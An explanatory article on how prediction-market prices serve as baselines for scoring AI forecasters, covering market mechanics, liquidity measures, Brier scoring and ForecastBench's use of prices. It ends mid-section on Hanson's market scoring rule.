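# Market Prices as Baselines for AI Forecasters When Markets Are Thin

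## Market prices, forecasting benchmarks and the Brier score

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event, such as an election result or an interest-rate decision. A contract's price serves as a running estimate of the event's probability. Researchers who test AI systems on forecasting ask a language model for probabilities on a set of questions and compare them with the market prices for the same questions, known as the market baseline. This baseline is hard to beat on a heavily traded presidential election, but most markets see far less trading. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the top 1% of events on Polymarket, the largest prediction market that settles its trades on a blockchain, account for 64.0% of the money traded. A thin market is one with few traders, little trading, a wide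 gap between buying and selling offers, or little money on offer. Its price can be a poor estimate, in which case beating it is weaker evidence of forecasting skill.

### Why a price reads as a probability

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a named event happens by a set date, and nothing otherwise, trades at $0.30. A trader who puts the chance at 40% expects to get back $0.40 for every $0.30 spent, so they buy. A trader who puts it at 20% sells, or pays $0.70 for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until the two balance. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard reading that a price of $0.30 corresponds to a probability of roughly 30%.

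That reading needs assumptions, and economists were slow to write them down. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, supplied a set. Let a trader have wealth y and believe the event has probability q, while the price is π. If the trader has logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of wealth is worth the same, the best number of contracts to buy is

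y × (q − π) / (π × (1 − π)),

where a negative number means selling. The market clears when purchases equal sales, and if wealth has nothing to do with belief, that happens only when π equals the average of the q's. Two traders with $100 each and beliefs of 20% and 40% show it: at $0.30 one wants to sell 47.6 contracts and the other wants to buy 47.6. Give the optimist $300 instead and the balance shifts to $0.35, because in general the price is an average of beliefs weighted by wealth.

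The price equals the mean belief if traders have log utility, treat the price as fixed, have no outside stake in the event to hedge, and have wealth unrelated to their beliefs. With other attitudes to risk, the price differs from the mean, though usually by little. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz spread beliefs evenly over a range of ten percentage points, the price typically stayed within one percentage point of the mean. The gap grew as traders disagreed more, and it was largest for prices near 0 and 1.

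An objection by the economist Charles Manski prompted this work. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2005) assumed that traders care only about expected profit and therefore stake their whole budget whenever the price differs from their belief. Under that assumption, a price of $0.30 means that people who put the chance above 30% hold 30% of the money, but the mean belief could be anywhere from about 9% to about 51%. It is about 9% if those people think the chance is just over 30% and everyone else thinks it is zero. It is about 51% if they are certain of the event and everyone else thinks the chance is just under 30%. In general, for a price π the mean belief can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π², which at $0.50 is a range from 25% to 75%.

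Wolfers and Zitzewitz treat this as the extreme case, and they have some evidence. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at $0.55, while about 62% of people in polls thought Bush the likelier winner. They worked out which distributions of belief could produce both numbers under several attitudes to risk, and the implied mean belief was close to 55% in each case. This is an easy test, as they partly concede, because their approximation works best for prices near one half. Their disagreement with Manski is about how traders take risk and how widely traders' beliefs vary, and Manski's final version accepts that log utility yields the budget-weighted mean. Both models, however, assume that no single trader can move the price, which is the first assumption to fail in a thin market.

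### Exchanges, play money and polls

Polymarket and Kalshi are real-money exchanges that run on an order book, a list of standing offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks). The spread is the gap between the best bid and the best ask, and the midpoint is halfway between them. In Polymarket's example, the best bid is $0.34 and the best ask is $0.40, so the site shows $0.37, a price at which nobody has offered to trade. If the spread exceeds $0.10, the site instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be hours or weeks old.

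Manifold uses play money, and its users write the questions. EA Forum's *Manifold Markets* entry explains that the fee for creating a market becomes the pool against which others trade. An automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price, takes the other side of each trade, so no second trader has to be present. On yes/no questions, the formula holds constant a weighted geometric mean of the YES and NO shares in the pool. With equal weights, the quoted probability is the fraction of the pool's shares that are NO, so a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares quotes 50%. If someone bets 50 units of play money on YES, the pool gains 50 shares of each kind, then gives the bettor YES shares until the product of the two holdings is back at 10,000. That leaves 66.7 YES and 150 NO shares, which raises the quote to 69%. The same bet against a pool of 1,000 and 1,000 raises it only to 52%, so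 a bettor with the same information can produce quotes 17 points apart depending on the size of the pool.

Metaculus combines probabilities submitted by its users rather than running a market. A former chief technology officer of the site calls it "non-market-based" in the magazine Asterisk (2026). Atanasov and colleagues call this design a prediction poll. If one person submits 40% and another 10%, a statistical rule merges the two, and nobody has to take the other side of a bet. The RAND Forecasting Initiative also aggregates forecasts without trading.

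Benchmark builders tend to put all of these under one label. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a continually refreshed test of AI forecasters, uses "market" for both prediction markets and forecast aggregation sites, as a footnote explains. Of the 2,060 market questions in its original bank, 915 came from Polymarket, 405 from Manifold, 722 from Metaculus and 18 from RAND. Fewer than half therefore had a real-money price, and more than a third had no price at all. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, lists Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket together as "prediction markets". The shared label becomes a problem when someone asks how liquid the baseline was, because a poll has no direct measure of liquidity.

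### The Brier score and calibration

The Brier score is the average of (f − o)² over all questions, where f is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and an uninformed forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The outcome comes from resolution, the official decision on whether the event took place.

Suppose the market stands at 0.30 and a model says 0.20. If the event does not happen, the market scores 0.09 and the model 0.04. The model's edge, the market's score minus its own, is +0.05. If the event happens, the scores are 0.49 and 0.64, and the edge is −0.15. Which forecast was better? One question cannot settle it. If the true probability is p, the expected score of a forecast f works out as

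(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is smallest when f equals p, so a forecaster does best by reporting an honest probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. In the example, the two forecasts tie on average if the true chance is 25%. The model scores better on average if the chance is lower, and the market scores better if it is higher.

Publications use different scales, so their scores may not be directly comparable. Atanasov and colleagues use an older version of the Brier score that sums the error over both possible outcomes. It runs from 0 to 2 and, for a yes/no question, is exactly twice the figure above. Epoch AI's page shows a "Brier Index" on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, so higher is better.

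A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Good calibration does not guarantee a good Brier score. Suppose thirty of a hundred questions resolve yes. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another says 60% on forty questions, of which twenty-four happen, and 10% on the other sixty, of which six happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores better, at 0.15, by separating likely events from unlikely ones. The term is also used more loosely. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polymarket market as well-calibrated when its price a week before resolution was within 0.25 of the outcome. A market that correctly priced a coin toss at 50% would always fail that test,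 because its price would be 0.5 away from either outcome.

Evaluators mostly test AI forecasters on open questions, which have not yet resolved, because a model's training data may contain the answers to closed ones. Karger and colleagues note that developers' stated knowledge cut-offs can be inaccurate, that later rounds of training may add newer facts, and that a fixed set of past questions goes out of date as models advance. Answers to open questions cannot leak because they do not exist yet, but evaluators must wait for the outcomes before they can score the forecasts.

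Even when the outcomes are known, a raw Brier score is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on how difficult the questions are. A perfect forecaster still has an expected score of p(1 − p), where p is the true chance of the event. That is about 0.05 on questions with a true chance of 5%, and 0.25 on coin tosses. A model that scores 0.10 on easy questions may therefore be worse than one that scores 0.22 on hard ones. An Asterisk article ran into this problem when comparing real-money platforms with Manifold and Metaculus, and abandoned the comparison because too few questions overlapped. Scoring a second forecaster on the same questions largely cancels the effect of difficulty, and a market that already trades those questions can serve as that forecaster.

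### Four measures of a thin market

Liquidity is how much people can trade at or near the current price without moving it. No exchange publishes it as a single figure. Kalshi's *Get Market* data feed, for example, has separate fields for the best bid and ask, the quantity on offer at each, the last price, lifetime volume, 24-hour volume, and open interest (contracts still held). Researchers generally measure liquidity by volume, number of traders, spread and depth, and a market can look thick by one measure and thin by another.

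Volume is the easiest measure to find and the easiest to misread. An Asterisk article counted 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket about risks such as wars and bank failures, with $3.8 billion traded in total. The average was about $1.3 million per market, but the median was $82,000. Volume can be counted as contracts at their $1 face value or as the cash that changed hands, so a purchase of 1,000 contracts at $0.05 adds either $1,000 or $50. *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted* (Slivkoff, 2025) showed that many dashboards also added up both sides of each Polymarket trade, recording a $4.13 sale as $8.26. Slivkoff's firm, Paradigm, has invested in Kalshi, Polymarket's competitor, but the records are public and others have made the same correction. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) put the exchange's trading from late 2022 to April 2026 at $60.9 billion before removing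 the duplicate records and $28.6 billion after. A benchmark that admits only markets above $10,000 in volume may therefore include some with half that. Fake trades inflate the count further. Fortune (2025) reported that Columbia University researchers judged a quarter of Polymarket's trading over three years to be artificial.

Volume also measures past trading rather than current liquidity. Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?* explains why one bet can swing a market with a long history of trading. If people have already traded 100,000 units, those bets are locked in, and a newcomer can trade only against whoever is willing to trade now. Manifold's yes/no markets do grow more liquid as people arrive, but this is because Manifold adds 20 units to the pool for each of the first 100 traders, not because of past volume.

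Counting traders helps distinguish broad participation from heavy trading by one rich bettor or bot. Mancino and colleagues therefore rank markets by dollars, transactions and distinct wallets together. They could not do this for Kalshi, whose trade data have no user identifiers. The number of wallets is an imperfect measure of the number of people, and it doesn't show who sets the price. Market makers are the traders who leave standing offers for others to accept. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) measured how widely this activity was shared in 600 Polymarket markets. The median market had the equivalent of 32 equal-sized market makers, while the most concentrated had the equivalent of about three.

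The spread limits how far the displayed midpoint could drift before anyone had a reason to trade. In Dubach's sample, the median spread was about 4% of the midpoint for markets priced near one half and about 18% for those priced under $0.10. These percentages equal roughly 2 cents at a price of $0.50 but under 1 cent at $0.05. A researcher who screens out wide spreads in percentage terms will therefore discard long shots that a screen in cents would keep.

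Depth is the amount on offer at the best price and at the prices behind it. A market can have a tight spread but little depth. In the markets Dubach studied, the best price held a median of 14% of the money at the ten nearest price levels. Markets with more volume tend to be deeper, but the link is loose. In Dubach's regression, a market with twice the volume had about a third more depth, other things equal. Longer-lived markets and those priced near 0 or 1 were also deeper. Volume, lifespan, price and topic together explained 57% of the variation in depth. A contract with $2 million of past trading can have an almost empty book on the day a benchmark copies its price, while a week-old contract with $3,000 of past trading can have a market maker quoting $0.48 and $0.49 for thousands of contracts.

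## Five ways a market price enters an AI forecaster's score

ForecastBench, the benchmark that Karger and colleagues introduced, has used the market price in five ways. The price serves as a baseline for models to beat, as information in a model's prompt, and as a measure of each question's difficulty. The 2024 version also used it to fill in forecasts that a model failed to give and to stand in for the outcome until a question resolved. A bad price distorts the results differently in each case, and it may not change the forecasters' ranking at all if they all answer the same questions.

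### A round of ForecastBench

Every two weeks the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, issues 500 questions. Half are market questions, such as Manifold's "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in a template from a public time series. One asks whether riots in the Philippines over a given 30 days will exceed the previous year's average. Forecasters give one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

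According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, the institute draws the questions ten days before forecasts are due, publishes them at the start of the due date, and accepts answers until the end of that day. Each market question comes with a freeze value, the market price on the day of the draw, which is ten days old when forecasters receive it.

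Karger and colleagues preferred markets with a lot of human trading, reasoning that these markets tend to have better-written questions. They then aimed to draw questions equally from each platform, so a heavily traded Polymarket contract counted no more than a play-money market or a poll.

The institute relaunched the benchmark in October 2025 with two leaderboards. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes them. The Baseline board is for models without tools, and their prompts leave out the market price. The Tournament board allows any method, and the prompts include the price. An entrant's overall score is the plain average of its market score and its dataset score, so any distortion in the market score changes the overall score by half as much.

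Since March 2026 the institute has reported these scores on the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

100 × (1 − √(mean Brier score)).

A mean Brier score of 0.09 becomes an index of 70. The Forecasting Research Institute first described the index as strictly proper, but conceded that it is not after a reader objected. On a single question, someone who thinks an event is 60% likely maximises the expected index by answering 100%. The problem fades as the number of questions grows, and on a fixed set of questions the index ranks forecasters exactly as the Brier score does.

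The human comparison comes from superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Thirty-nine of them answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the institute uses their median forecast.

### The price as opponent

The simplest way to use a market price is as a competing forecast. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) built a baseline forecaster that uses no AI. It repeats the price on market questions, and on dataset questions it gives the historical rate at which questions of that type resolved yes. Murphy then asked whether AI systems that search the web and reason for several minutes could do better.

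What such a contest measures depends on how good the price is, and a little algebra shows how. Let q be the best probability that the public evidence allows when the forecast is made. Write the market price as m = q + e and the forecast as f = q + d. Then e is the market error, and d is the forecaster's own error. If events with a best probability of q happen a share q of the time, the formula for the expected Brier score gives

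market: e² + q(1 − q)
forecaster: d² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) is the same for both and drops out when one is subtracted from the other. The forecaster's expected edge is therefore

e² − d².

If an event has q = 0.30 and a model answers 0.275, then d = −0.025 and d² = 0.000625. A thin market might price the event at 0.375, which makes e = 0.075, e² = 0.005625, and the expected edge +0.005. A liquid market might price it at 0.32, which makes e² = 0.0004 and the expected edge about −0.0002. In expectation, the same forecast beats the thin market and loses to the liquid one.

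With the price at 0.375, the model gains 0.065 if the event doesn't happen and loses 0.135 if it does. Weighted by 0.70 and 0.30, these sum to +0.005, which matches the first figure.

A forecaster who knows q exactly has d = 0 and an expected edge of e², which is the most anyone working from public evidence can achieve on average. That maximum is 0.0004 against the liquid price and fourteen times higher against the thin one. A large edge therefore requires a large market error, and a model with a small edge over accurate prices may be close to the best possible. Averaged over many questions, the model beats the market if its mean squared error is lower. A model whose typical error is five percentage points will beat markets that are typically off by seven and lose to those typically off by three.

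The algebra assumes that the price's departure from q is unrelated to the outcome. Insider trading breaks that assumption. If someone who knows the result buys, the price moves away from q and towards the truth, and even a forecaster who makes the best possible use of public evidence will score worse than the price.

### The price in place of an outcome

Some market questions take years to resolve. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another AI forecasting system, lists 76 ForecastBench market questions with resolution dates as late as December 31, 2050. In the 2024 design, Karger and colleagues used the market price in place of the outcome until a question resolved, scoring each forecast by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast of the previous day. They argued that crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. Once the real outcome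 was in, they replaced the score. Conference slides from ForecastBench (2025) give the same rule.

In the notation above, the distance between forecast and price is f − m = d − e, so the provisional score is (d − e)². A forecaster who copies the price has d = e and gets a perfect score of zero, while one who knows q gets e², which is worse. The table applies this to four forecasts when q = 0.30 and the price is 0.375.

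| Forecast | Expected edge, scored on outcomes (higher is better) | Squared distance from the price (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.300 (knows q) | +0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| 0.275 | +0.0050 | 0.0100 |
| 0.325 | +0.0050 | 0.0025 |
| 0.375 (copies the price) | 0 | 0 |

The forecaster that copies the price ranks last when scored on outcomes and first when scored on distance from the price. The forecasts of 0.275 and 0.325 are equally far from q, but distance scoring penalizes one four times as much as the other because it lies on the opposite side of q from the price.

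Karger and colleagues' defence has some merit, because they scored against the latest price, which may have become more accurate since the forecast. Suppose the market error has shrunk from e to e′ by the scoring day. News will also have changed the best probability, but if its effect is unpredictable, it adds the same amount to everyone's expected penalty. Apart from that, the expected penalty is (e − e′)² for the copier and e′² for the person who knew q, so the copier still scores better if more than half of the original error is left. For example, if the price of 0.375 has fallen only to 0.34 with no news, e′ is 0.04 and the copier scores better. Traders in a busy market should soon correct such an error because they can make money by doing so, but in a market that nobody visits it can last until the question closes.

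The institute no longer seems to score open questions this way on the Tournament board. The July 2024 human set had 90 market questions, but the April 2026 leaderboard that Murphy reproduces lists only 56 for the superforecasters, and the August figure was 57. The count would be expected to rise slowly like this if the board scored only resolved questions. The change makes the sample smaller, since a third of the human market questions were still open after two years.

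### The price in place of a missing answer

The 2024 rules also used the price to fill in missing forecasts. If a model gave no forecast on a market question, Karger and colleagues substituted the crowd forecast from the due date. For a dataset question, they substituted 0.5. They admitted that the market rule might look too generous, but said they did not want anyone to gain an advantage by scraping the market websites.

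A blank is scored as the market's due-date price, so its edge is exactly zero. A team would therefore do better to leave a question blank whenever it expected its own squared error to exceed the market's. A blank was also better than copying the freeze value, the price given in the prompt, because the due-date price was ten days fresher. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis of ForecastBench's public data and scoring code, reports that on 3,175 resolved questions with both prices known, the due-date price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the freeze value 0.0843.

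The current rule for missing forecasts is less clear. Dominus reports that a model must answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard and that missing forecasts now become 0.5, but also found that the "Imputed Forecaster", an artificial entrant in the benchmark's data, matches the due-date price on every resolved market question. The 95% requirement limits how much the choice between 0.5 and the price affects scores. If a team skipped a random 5% of market questions, entering 0.5 for them would worsen its average Brier score by about 0.009 compared with entering the price. That is still enough to matter between two entrants near the top, but a team can avoid the penalty by answering every question.

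### The price as a yardstick of difficulty

Because a raw Brier score depends on how hard the questions are, the institute applies a difficulty adjustment. Murphy sets out the formula from the institute's technical report: take the forecaster's Brier score on a question, subtract an estimate of the question's difficulty, and add back the average difficulty c so that the result stays on a familiar scale. For market questions, the estimate of difficulty is the market's own Brier score. The adjusted score is then

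(f − o)² − (m − o)² + c,

where m is the price on the due date. The first two terms are the edge with its sign reversed, so a forecaster's average adjusted score is c minus their average edge. Although the leaderboard looks like a table of absolute accuracy, its market column is a table of edges.

The superforecasters' entry shows the steps. On their 57 resolved market questions, their median forecast had a raw Brier score of 0.0830 and the price had 0.1003, an edge of 0.0173. In August 2026 the average difficulty c was 0.0769. Subtracting the edge gives 0.0596, which converts to a Brier Index of 75.6, the leaderboard figure. Dominus, who reconstructed this calculation, also noticed that the superforecasters' published index had been 80.3 in April. Their forecasts and edge had not changed, but c had risen by 37% as other questions resolved. Index figures from different dates are therefore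 not comparable. The rise in c also narrows the gaps between entrants. The superforecasters were 4.0 points above the due-date price in April and 3.3 points above it in August.

On the Baseline board, the institute instead estimates difficulty with a two-way fixed-effects model, a regression that fits a separate term for each forecaster and each question to the observed scores. A question counts as hard if the forecasters who answered it did worse on it than they usually do. The institute told Dominus that the due-date price is a fair standard for Tournament entrants because they can look up current information, which Baseline models cannot do.

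#### Why the price cancels on shared questions

Suppose every forecaster answers the same N questions. Forecaster j's average edge is

(1/N) × Σ (mᵢ − oᵢ)² − (1/N) × Σ (fᵢⱼ − oᵢ)²,

where i runs over the questions. The first sum contains prices and outcomes but no forecasts, so it is a single number A for everybody. The second is forecaster j's Brier score, Bⱼ. The average edge is A − Bⱼ, and the forecaster with the lowest Brier score must have the highest edge, the second-lowest the second-highest, and so on. For any two forecasters j and k the difference in edge is Bₖ − Bⱼ, with no price in it.

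The proof holds even if the price is a poor forecast. Replacing every mᵢ with a random number would leave the ranking unchanged. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) checked the identity on 25 ForecastBench rounds, and the two rankings agreed in every one, as the proof guarantees. The paper also proves that the price cancels when forecasters answer different questions, provided that a two-way fixed-effects model supplies the difficulty adjustment. The question's fixed effect then absorbs the price along with the question's other properties.

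A thin market therefore cannot make one model look better than another on shared questions. It can only move the market itself up or down the table, which changes how many models can claim to have beaten it. The overall ranking is a small exception. The Brier Index takes a square root before the institute averages the market and dataset halves, so a change in the market constant can widen or narrow the gaps between models' market scores and change a close overall result.

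#### What happens when the questions differ

The proof fails once A differs between forecasters. On the Tournament board, the institute sets the difficulty of a market question to exactly the market's Brier score. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, while AI systems have answered up to 3,076 resolved market questions from 33 rounds. A 2026 model has no questions in common with the superforecasters, and neither did GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025. Bastani and colleagues say that the comparison between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters is extrapolated through intermediate models. That is true for dataset questions, but on market questions the two are compared through the market price.

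The market's expected Brier score is e² + q(1 − q), where q(1 − q) is the question's real difficulty and e² is due to the market's own error. Subtracting the whole score treats both as difficulty, so a forecaster gets credit for every question on which the market was wrong. If two forecasters are equally skilled, with the same average d², but one answers questions on which the price is typically off by 7.5 percentage points and the other answers questions on which it is typically off by 2, the first will have an edge 0.0052 higher.

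That is about the size of the gap at the top of the leaderboard. In August 2026 the leading system on market questions, from Cassi AI, had an edge of 0.0220, which was 0.0047 more than the superforecasters' 0.0173. Nobody has measured the market error on either set of questions, and it could favour either side. The price had a worse Brier score on the superforecasters' questions (0.1003) than on the whole pool (0.0769), but this could be due to harder questions, worse prices or chance, as there were only 57 outcomes.

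There is still evidence for the adjustment. The institute simulated forecasters of known skill answering different questions and checked how well several scoring methods recovered their true ranking. According to Dominus's summary of the test, the rank correlation with the true ranking was 0.91 for the difficulty-adjusted score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. Some of the simulations deliberately used questions whose difficulty differed between the market and the forecasters. The institute gives the market's score full weight because it holds that a forecaster should rank above the market only by outperforming it.

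Live data are less reassuring. If the market's Brier score measured only question difficulty, the average forecaster's score should be about 0.10 worse on a question where the market's was 0.10 worse. Dominus found that it was only about 0.067 worse. Mistakes in the price that the forecasters did not share would produce that pattern. So would forecasters hedging towards 50%, because they lose less than the market when a near-certain event goes the other way. The regression cannot separate these explanations. Dominus then reweighted the superforecasters' questions so that their prices were spread between 0 and 1 like those of the whole pool. Their edge moved only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. This rules out a mismatch in prices as the explanation for the edge, but the reweighting treated a price of 0.30 the same whether it came from a busy market or an empty one.

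These details bear on a public argument. In April 2026 Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, pointed out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8. By July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi had overtaken them on those questions. Cassi took the lead on June 29, 50 days after the date in the name of its new entry. The institute's waiting period for new entrants is also 50 days, so the lead changed because a new system joined the board, not because of the drift in c.

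The institute acknowledges in its post that it last collected superforecasts in 2024, that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that past forecasts from people working largely alone are not a live competitor. The institute has announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. If the AI systems answer the same questions in that round, the price will cancel out of the comparison, and the quality of the 2024 markets will no longer affect it.

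### The price in the prompt

A model that receives the price can use it as evidence. Whether this helps depends on the size and direction of the model's error and the market's. In the earlier example, q = 0.30 and the model's own estimate is 0.275. If the model averages its estimate with the liquid price of 0.32, it gets 0.2975, which is much closer to q than either number. Averaging with the thin price of 0.375 gives 0.325, which is exactly as far from q as the model's own estimate. Averaging helps in the liquid case because the two errors are small and lie on opposite sides of q, so they mostly cancel. In the thin case, the market's error is large enough to erase that gain.

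Some models repeat the price instead of averaging. When Bastani and colleagues relaunched the benchmark, GPT-4.5 led all language models on market questions, including several newer ones. They found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It returned the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Copying also obscured how much models were improving. The best models' Brier scores on market questions improved by 0.015 a year on the Tournament board, where prompts included prices, and by 0.036 a year on the Baseline board, where they did not.

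The institute queries its baseline models twice on identical questions, once with the freeze value in the prompt and once without, which shows how much the price adds to a model's score. Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs over 30 runs. The price raised the Brier Index in 29 of the 30 runs, by a median of 15.7 points. The models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than an uninformed guess, and 68.1 with it.

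Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by returning a market price unchanged. The due-date price has an edge of zero by definition, so its adjusted score is c, or 0.0769, which is an index of 72.3. Entrants can't count on reaching that by copying the price in their prompt, because it is the older freeze value, whose Brier score is 0.0076 worse. Copying the freeze value gives an index of 70.9. The baseline models scored 68.1, so on average their changes to the price made it worse. The superforecasters were 4.7 points above the freeze-value copying score and Cassi was 5.7 above it, but most of the leaderboard was below it. Both copying figures assume a representative sample of questions and change whenever c does.

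The superforecasters also saw market prices. All 90 of their market questions came with a freeze value, and one forecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Comparing them with a model that has no access to prices would favour the humans.

High agreement with the price does not prove copying, however. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0 or 1, where any competent forecaster will land close to it, so a correlation of 0.95 could come from independent work. GPT-4.5's 26 exact matches are much harder to explain by independent work. Dominus found that 77 of 531 entries had correlations above 0.95 and only nine above 0.99, and warned that outside teams' methods are unknown because they do not publish their prompts.

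No score computed from the submitted probabilities can distinguish a forecaster who copied the market price from one who reached the same number independently. Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems itself, measures whether forecasts add anything to the price. It fits a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price, adds the forecasters' probabilities as a second input, and records how much the fit improves. Forecasts that always equal the price don't improve the fit, whether they were copied or made independently. The measure is too noisy to rank individual models. When Vaticinus compared the rankings from random halves of the questions, their reliability was 0.09, against 0.87 for the Brier score, so it applies the measure to whole groups of forecasters. Even for groups, the result depends on liquidity, because any competent forecaster can add more to a price with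 a large error.

Withholding the price does not fully solve the problem either, because a model with web access can look it up. Murphy reports that the three leading search-based systems on the April 2026 leaderboard all received the crowd estimate in their prompts, but a system's use of market prices is not always so explicit. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test of an AI system on Federal Reserve rate decisions. In its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and before an earlier meeting it had listed Polymarket among its anchors.

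## Why a lightly traded price is a noisy and biased probability

On average, a forecaster working from public evidence can beat a price by at most e², the square of the market error. Traders keep that error small when they can profit by removing it. In a thin market, the profit may not cover the costs of trading, or there may be nobody to trade with, so the error stays in the price. How this happens differs between order books and automated market makers.

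### Errors inside the spread

Suppose the best bid for a contract is $0.30 and the best ask is $0.45, so the midpoint is $0.375. If the best probability q is 0.30, the midpoint is 7.5 percentage points too high, but a trader who knows this can't profit by trading immediately. Selling at the bid would earn nothing on average, and buying at the ask would lose $0.15. Anyone whose probability lies between 0.30 and 0.45 likewise has no reason to accept either offer, so the midpoint can be off by up to half the spread without prompting a trade that would correct it.

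A fee of one cent per contract would widen this range to between $0.29 and $0.46. Dubach's *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) reports that since an upgrade in April 2026, Polymarket has charged fees to traders who accept standing offers, at rates that vary by category, with geopolitics exempt.

The trader could instead post an offer to sell at $0.40, which would lower the midpoint to $0.35 without any trade. If someone accepted, the trader would expect to make $0.10 per contract. But it's possible that no one would accept, and the most likely buyer is someone with fresher news. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the spread as compensation for these risks. The spread narrows when many market makers compete by undercutting each other, but a thin market may have only one market maker or none.

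The automated trading strategy in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) computes its own probability for each contract and does not trade when that probability falls between the bid and the ask. When it does trade on thin Kalshi books, part of the order often goes unfilled, so some of the pricing error can remain even after the trade.

Across Dubach's 13.5 million records, each covering one outcome of a Polymarket market on one day, the median spread was 3.8 cents, but a quarter of the records had spreads of 26 cents or more. The midpoint could therefore be off by about 2 percentage points at the median spread and by 13 or more in the widest quarter.

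Another fifth of the records failed Dubach's test for a live quote. When a Polymarket book is empty, the data feed carries a placeholder midpoint of 0.5, so a program that copies it records a 50% forecast that nobody made. If only one side is missing, the feed fills it with 0 or 1. A contract with a bid at $0.30 and no ask appears to have a midpoint of $0.65.

### Midpoint, last trade and ask as baselines

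A benchmark could use the midpoint, the last trade or the ask as its market baseline. The table gives the squared market error of each for the book with a bid of $0.30 and an ask of $0.45, assuming the last trade was equally likely to have been at either price.

| Baseline | q = 0.30 | q = 0.375 | Average if q is equally likely to be anywhere in the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint (0.375) | 0.0056 | 0 | 0.0019 |
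| Last trade (0.30 or 0.45) | 0.0113 | 0.0056 | 0.0075 |
| Ask (0.45) | 0.0225 | 0.0056 | 0.0075 |

The last trade equals the midpoint plus or minus half the spread, so its expected squared error exceeds the midpoint's by s²/4, where s is the spread. At a spread of one cent the difference is 0.000025, which is negligible. At 15 cents it is 0.0056, more than the gap between the leading AI system and the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions. Polymarket shows the last trade once the spread exceeds $0.10, so it uses the noisier number when the difference is largest.

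Last trades also create the appearance of news. If buyers and sellers arrive at random, the recorded price jumps between $0.30 and $0.45 while nobody changes their mind. The economist Richard Roll turned this bounce into a measure of the spread, as Hassoun (2026) explains in *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets*:

s ≈ 2 × √(−covariance of successive price changes).

Here the covariance is −0.0056, from which the formula recovers the 15-cent spread. A researcher with only a trade history can use the formula to estimate how much of the price movement is bid-ask bounce, as long as nothing else makes successive price changes correlated.

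The ask is on average as inaccurate as the last trade, but its error is always upward. Buying YES costs $0.45 and buying NO costs $0.70 (one dollar minus the YES bid), so the implied probabilities add up to 115%. The midpoint is a better estimate of the probability, but the ask is the right price for calculating what a trader would have earned. *OpenMarket* (2026), a dataset paper on short-dated Polymarket contracts, warns that simulated trading at midpoints can overstate profits.

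A single small order can still move the midpoint. A bid of $0.40 for five contracts commits $2 and raises the midpoint in this book from 37.5% to 42.5%, whatever the bidder's motive. Researchers therefore screen midpoints before using them. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) requires spreads of at most 50 cents and midpoints that add up to within 30% of 1 across all temperature ranges on a given day. These screens kept 86% of observations. They are loose, since a 50-cent spread allows a midpoint to be off by 25 points.

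### The cost of moving an automated market maker

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that an automated market maker is worth its cost when counterparties are scarce and that order books work better once enough traders arrive. Polymarket began with an automated market maker.

The standard design is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed as a remedy for thin markets. In Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007), anyone may replace the current probability with their own. They receive the score of their number minus the score of the number they replaced, where the score is b times the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Someone who raises the price from p₀ to p₁ gains b × ln(p₁/p₀) if the event happens. If it does not, they lose

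b × ln((1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)),

which is what the move costs up front.

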